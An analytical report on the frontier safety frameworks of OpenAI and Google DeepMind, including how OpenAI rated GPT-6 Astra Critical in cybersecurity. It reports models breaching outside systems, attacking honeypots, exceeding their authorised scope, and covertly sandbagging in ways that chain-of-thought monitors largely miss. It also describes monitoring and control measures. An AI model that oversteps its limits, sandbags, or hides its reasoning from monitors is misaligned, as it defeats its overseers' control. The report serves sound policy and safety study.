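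The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other policies deal with lesser harms.

### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI measures a capability before each major release, and prepares safeguards for it, if it is a "Tracked Category". To become one, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

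- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach the scale defined above.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using tools such as those available in 2021.
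- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once the triggering event has happened.

Three categories meet all five criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat.

| Category | High | Critical |
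|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Develops working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal |
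| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI would consider research fully automated if either an AI agent were better than human research scientists or models improved by one generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace, about four weeks per generation, would have to continue for several months.

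Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires a doubling of the normal rate of progress, compared with OpenAI's fivefold mark. The companies measure progress differently, but an acceleration like the 1.9-fold one METR found at Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's mark. OpenAI calls this mark a lagging indicator, so it would give little warning. The earlier sign is a superhuman research agent, but the framework sets no specific test for one.

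Some dangers fail the criteria for Tracked Categories because nobody can measure them well or because they do not cause severe harm directly. OpenAI studies these as "Research Categories", which include sandbagging, acting for long periods without human direction, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Another Research Category is a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which METR had used as a main example in its 2023 proposal. OpenAI has set no High or Critical level for this ability, and the response it lists is to make the ability a Tracked Category.

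Version 2 also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures deal with how people use a model after release, and no level of persuasive ability can now delay a release under the framework.

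### What High and Critical require

A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. Such a model could cause harm without being released, for example by breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure or helping a malicious employee.

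Some requirements for High models also apply before release. All three categories require security controls during development. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI, because a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring would weaken the company's control over every other risk. In the self-improvement category, security controls are the only requirement at High.

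For those security controls, OpenAI lists practices such as using multifactor authentication, keeping staff on call around the clock and requiring several people to approve changes to critical systems. It refers to industry standards such as ISO 27001 rather than RAND's security levels, so outsiders cannot easily tell which attackers it expects the controls to stop.

OpenAI has not written an equivalent list for Critical models. In all three categories, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". This is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's current one, because it does not depend on what competitors do. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, with no required minimum or outside approval, so it can end the halt as soon as it decides which measures are sufficient and puts them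 in place.

OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. Version 2 of the framework was still the published text at that time.

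### From test to decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to AI agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and to major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights.

OpenAI begins testing with automated tests it calls "scalable evaluations". For each one, it sets in advance the score that would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

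Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. It considers test scores but is not bound by them. With Astra, and in 2025 with models that had advanced biological abilities, OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out that a threshold had been reached. This is sensible because negative test results are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

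If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a misaligned model. Against malicious users, it can argue that they cannot get the model to help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model:

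- cannot carry out the harm on its own,
- reliably acts on human values or follows instructions,
- is under oversight that would detect and stop it, or
- lacks the access it would need.

These arguments resemble a safety case, though OpenAI did not use that term in 2025. OpenAI also used to judge safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

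The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or finds the safeguards inadequate. Its recommendation is not binding. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without the group, and that the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so the group has little independence from the people it advises.

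The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board provides a stronger check. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the committee as a panel of four led by Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist. His oversight is a key part of the agreements under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a business. Kolter said the committee can request delays until the company has taken certain measures, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the committee makes.

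OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it considers them necessary. It promises outside testing only if such testing is "available and feasible" and OpenAI decides that the model warrants it. In November 2026 it went further, agreeing to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

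### The Preparedness team

Around the time Version 2 appeared, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of the Preparedness team, had left that role weeks earlier and become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. The company had not publicly announced the change. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had also left the post without an announcement, in July 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams.

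OpenAI described the change as a restructuring, though critics could reasonably conclude that it had disbanded the team. The spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing version 2 and would probably remain involved in some capacity. OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 also mentions a Head of Preparedness, so the post still existed, or existed again, a year later. The evidence supports a loss of continuity more than an end to the work, since two heads left the role within a year while the company was rewriting the policy they were responsible for.

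### The adjustment clause

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, and OpenAI's own safeguards do less to protect the world. The framework therefore allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in the capability area concerned. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also:

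- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The obvious criticism is that it only slows such a race. If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more careful. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others would end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and each unsafe model that others release makes it easier to argue that one more adds little risk.

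METR's 2023 proposal allowed a similar exception only as a last resort, but OpenAI's clause does not require the company to try anything else first. Its approval requirements are also looser than those in Anthropic's rule on marginal risk, which requires the consent of both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI follows its usual procedure, in which the chief executive decides and the board may step in.

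By late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, were also proposing that developers agree on capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Common standards would remove the disadvantage for companies that take more precautions. Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

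### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties. It is the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

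Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance, which affects what regulators can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. Breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework would probably not violate that requirement.

The governance document's definition of severe risk covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial threshold is at most one-hundredth of the framework's.

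There are four risk categories, namely cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All of them except manipulation have three tiers. In cyber offence, the tiers correspond closely to High and Critical:

| Tier | What the model can do | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | No equivalent |
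| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial new ability by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | High, in nearly the same words |
| 3 | Develops attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Critical, in nearly the same words |

OpenAI thus did not set lower capability thresholds to match the much lower definition of harm. A model that could help cause 60 deaths, but not thousands, might fall within the document's definition of risk and still be in Tier 1. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, but the document has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt development at Critical.

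Loss of control covers models that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down. A Tier 2 model broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection in a range of tests, including by hiding its intentions from people or systems that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control. These tiers cover abilities, such as sandbagging, that the Preparedness Framework treats only as research topics. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

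Persuasion returns here as harmful manipulation, a category that includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. The category requires OpenAI to address these risks in a document with legal force, but it still sets no point at which the company must hold back a model.

### Safety cases for training

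Both frameworks concentrate on decisions about deployment. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The next month OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new version will combine safeguards for training and deployment and take better account of future models' capabilities and the environments they operate in. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the existing text dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

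In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called this an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. The company was still working on a new framework to turn these guidelines into fixed rules.

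The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguards. The developer should train the model not to misbehave, for example by removing tasks that reward cheating. It should contain the model in isolated environments and use versions of the model to search for ways to escape. It should also monitor the model as it works and keep records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The automated systems that score the model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions.

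OpenAI also proposed that several senior leaders, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and that each of them be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

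In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure these measures would be enough but thought they would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

By November OpenAI had made part of this compulsory. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room helps to enforce OpenAI's decisions about these jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system orders a job to stop, the model's output for that job is cut off within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job can run. These checks can stop an unauthorised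 job, but how much they improve safety depends on the quality of the safety cases OpenAI approves.

### A review at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI extended the idea to a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the lifecycle into three stages. OpenAI assesses the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next.

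The first stage is research, when OpenAI trains and tests the model. OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. The next stage is internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the model can then reach more of the internet, staff messages on Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. Isolation now protects less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, technical restrictions and live monitoring. The last stage is external deployment, when the model becomes available more broadly.

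The main change is the review before internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but its procedure mostly deals with the steps before a public release. An internal model can also have access to code and systems that no customer could reach. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases. It is less definite about who decides. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, with oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

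## How OpenAI applied its Critical cyber threshold to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. The company released it publicly four weeks after first suspecting that it had reached that level. During those weeks, OpenAI paused some work on the model, tightened its security and restarted a large training run before formally declaring that Astra had crossed the threshold.

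### From suspicion to release

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Its earlier models had reached High at most, a level first reached in February. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios also wrote that OpenAI might be the first leading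 developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

By 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Astra results and the July breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The breach had already led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy.

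OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model on 3 September with restrictions on the advanced cyber functions. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers.

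### The evidence for the designation

To rate Astra, OpenAI had to judge whether the model could attack many "hardened" (specially defended) systems without human help. The company relied on automated benchmarks, tests supervised by its own experts, and tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models.

Astra's best-known benchmark result, a score of 100% on ExploitBench, is also its least informative. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that past exposure to these flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this version,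 Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The expert-led tests come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and standard research tools, and let it direct up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser, and after 29 hours it had an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked it to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

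Other results also show a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Conducted by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (SRE-Bench, best of four attempts) | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Exploiting flaws in software similar to OpenAI's internal systems (Sandbox Bench) | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
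| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular's tests confirm the advance but do not show that Astra meets the whole definition. In those tests, Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. OpenAI's own experts reported success against two hardened products, which the company does not name because some systems may remain unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders cannot check how well defended the products were. It is also debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as the "many" systems in the definition.

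OpenAI resolved these doubts in the cautious direction, although a Critical rating also advertises a capable model.

No test score determined whether a model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI publishes indicative scores for its biological tests, such as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but the system card's text gives none for the cyber tests. OpenAI had also retired the tests it once used to identify High models, because recent models were scoring near the maximum. OpenAI also had to rate GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released on 22 September, which scored 81.7% on ExploitBench but at most 5.5% on the version with recent flaws. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence as a whole and recommended a rating below Critical, so GPT-6 Sol needed only the safeguards that OpenAI had used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

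### Safeguards during development

The Preparedness Framework does not list the safeguards OpenAI requires while it develops a Critical model, so the company had to work them out in August. It planned for both malicious users and unauthorised action by Astra.

According to the system card, OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra and limited who could use them. It monitored all of the model's tool use and sent alerts to staff who could stop the work. New versions had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then go through a period of restricted deployment before more employees could use them as coding agents.

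OpenAI also treated testing its models as a source of risk. It isolated research workloads more strongly so that a single compromised workload would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. In August it promised outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier evaluations.

### The case for release

OpenAI argued that Astra was safe enough to release because several barriers stood in the way of malicious users: Astra's training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that block dangerous answers, and action against suspicious accounts.

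On a set of adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models without the product's classifiers, so users of the product would face more obstacles. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with systems told to defeat its earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

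Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Those searches had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, an advantage over ordinary attackers. OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

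The case that Astra would not take unauthorised action depends first on its alignment. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added a honeypot, a decoy that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the honeypot in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

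OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they support a narrower claim than its description of Astra as "our most aligned model to date". A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for drawing general conclusions about alignment from statistics on mundane tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, which now states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In 8.83% of the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

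OpenAI's other defence is a monitoring system that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The system can pause a conversation, but it runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot stop the model.

Monitoring also became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the most important facts about the launch. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that the errors were deliberate. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

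The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion through external testing. When AISI told Astra how to word its reasoning, the model complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems without writing down any reasoning. AISI found that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra would succeed. It also could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

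This evidence weakens the findings that Astra is below other thresholds, such as Critical in biology and High in self-improvement, because a test can only place a model below a threshold if the model tries to do well. This is less of a concern for the cyber rating, since Astra demonstrated the capability. The evidence doesn't show that Astra hides its intentions when nobody asks it to.

The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Only a summary of that report is public. The outside testers each examined part of the evidence, and OpenAI itself made the overall judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

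### Who got the cyber capabilities

At launch, ordinary users could use Astra for defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits with it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI allowed more advanced work first for a small group of testers and later through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers that OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, and Daybreak Red gave access to a specialised model for advanced vulnerability research.

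How much help a user gets from Astra depends heavily on their level of access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit under the standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which fall outside that tier's intended scope. The higher completion rates would make a stolen Daybreak account valuable to an attacker, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

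Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also mistake legitimate users' ordinary activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity.

GPT-6 Cyber went further in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws within a scope that researchers set. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had rated only High. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and to help develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla's involvement gives these findings some outside confirmation. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said the model had helped Mozilla ship fixes to millions of users.

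OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, with all approved customers to follow. Its safeguards include checks for action outside the user's authorisation and protections against stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In a honeypot test, the model left an off-limits service alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions and every time with them.

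### How well the threshold worked as a decision rule

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra after the model had the capability, or at least after OpenAI could no longer rule it out. The first warning came from tests on a model that OpenAI had already trained and was using internally. The company required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools only after that warning. It had tightened some controls after the Hugging Face breach, but these fell short of the protections it thought a Critical model needed. OpenAI still applied the threshold four weeks before anyone outside the company could use the product.

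The precautionary finding of 6 August provided most of the rule's protection. By the time OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the large training run had resumed and the release was two days away. Version 2 of the framework lets OpenAI act on suspicion rather than wait for certainty, but the company decides how much suspicion is enough.

The threshold affected training as well as access, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the breach. The two-week pause followed the breach, while the requirements of 7 August followed the Astra results. OpenAI cited both the breach and the results when it explained the hold on its largest run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not reduce the capabilities of the version about to be released. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that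 they had a practical effect.

OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It announced these requirements together with the alarm, so the framework's halt at Critical did not cover work that already met them. This made the halt much weaker than a reader might expect from the word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with the position of Anthropic, which said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, and noted that neither company was stopping.

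OpenAI also continued to develop the capability after the first Critical rating, and two months later it had a model trained specifically for the work that led to the rating. In practice, OpenAI responded to a Critical rating by requiring more protection and choosing users more carefully. OpenAI judged its own product at every step, from first suspecting that a model might be Critical to choosing safeguards and deciding that they were sufficient.

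### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a more drastic decision than the one OpenAI made about Astra, although it had no capability threshold for this problem.

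OpenAI must show that a Critical model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, so misalignment matters to the cyber category even though it is not itself a Tracked Category. OpenAI had argued that GPT-6 Astra was safe to release partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at least as capable in cybersecurity, though this has not been established. If it was, OpenAI could not have made the same argument for it.

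The decision is therefore consistent with the framework, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the text. Although OpenAI has defined in some detail how capable a model must be before it needs Critical safeguards, it has not published how often a model may exceed its authority in tests and still be fit for release.

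## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a threshold for models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats this danger only as a research topic. In July, this was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list, and in October Google used the categories in version 3.1 to assess a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

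The first version of the framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0, from February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developer did not intend. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that this version also extended Google's safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that are advanced enough at AI research.

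### Critical levels, tracked levels and alert thresholds

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level (TCL), new in version 3.1, is the level at which the harm could be "significant" but not severe. Google does not quantify either term, although OpenAI quantifies severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the TCL and the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differ only in the use of "significant" or "severe". The reviewer still considers TCLs good practice, because under earlier versions most requirements for safeguards began only at a CCL.

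A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach a CCL before Google's next full assessment. Google sets the threshold slightly below the CCL and calls the gap a "safety buffer". For example, if a score of 80 on some test indicated a CCL and models gained at most 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. If a model scored 60, Google could assume that no model it built before the next assessment would reach the CCL. This reasoning fails if progress speeds up, so Google says it may then test more often or move the threshold.

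### From the first test to release

Before the first external release of a new model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, Google carries out a critical capability assessment. It consists mainly of "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threats. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate what others could get it to do.

For cyberattacks, Google judges the results by how much the model would lower an attacker's costs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's study of at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Staff split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

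If the hypothetical model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to predict danger poorly, but it also allows Google to change a threshold after a model has reached it.

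According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, if the analysis cannot rule out that the model has reached the CCL, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, and deployment safeguards make misuse harder, for example by training the model to refuse, checking users' identities, monitoring accounts and patching jailbreaks.

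Google then tests the safeguards and estimates the residual risk. It can consider how likely people are to misuse the model, how much the model may improve after the assessment, how widely Google will release it and what has happened with similar models. Google also prepares a safety case for a model at a CCL, but a TCL requires only the residual risk assessment. In both cases, the "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before release.

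The work continues after release, because incidents may show that the safeguards are weaker than Google thought. Any material change to the safety case goes back to the governance function.

Google compares each later version of a model with the version it last assessed, using information such as size and benchmark scores. It requires a new assessment only if a gain in ability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

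### Automated research and internal use

Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against misuse by employees.

Automated AI research can be dangerous even if the model is never released, so for this risk the process also covers "high-risk internal deployments". These are uses by Google's staff that could enable a severe threat, such as having the model build internal security infrastructure or automate research. The governance function must approve them in advance, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL. The safeguards must also work against the model itself, so they include limiting what it can do, auditing it and monitoring its actions.

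The evidence also differs. Misuse tests have to be conservative because an attacker may work harder than Google's testers to draw a dangerous ability out of a model. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may also judge a model by how much the company's own research has sped up. It considers a model's inclinations as well as its abilities.

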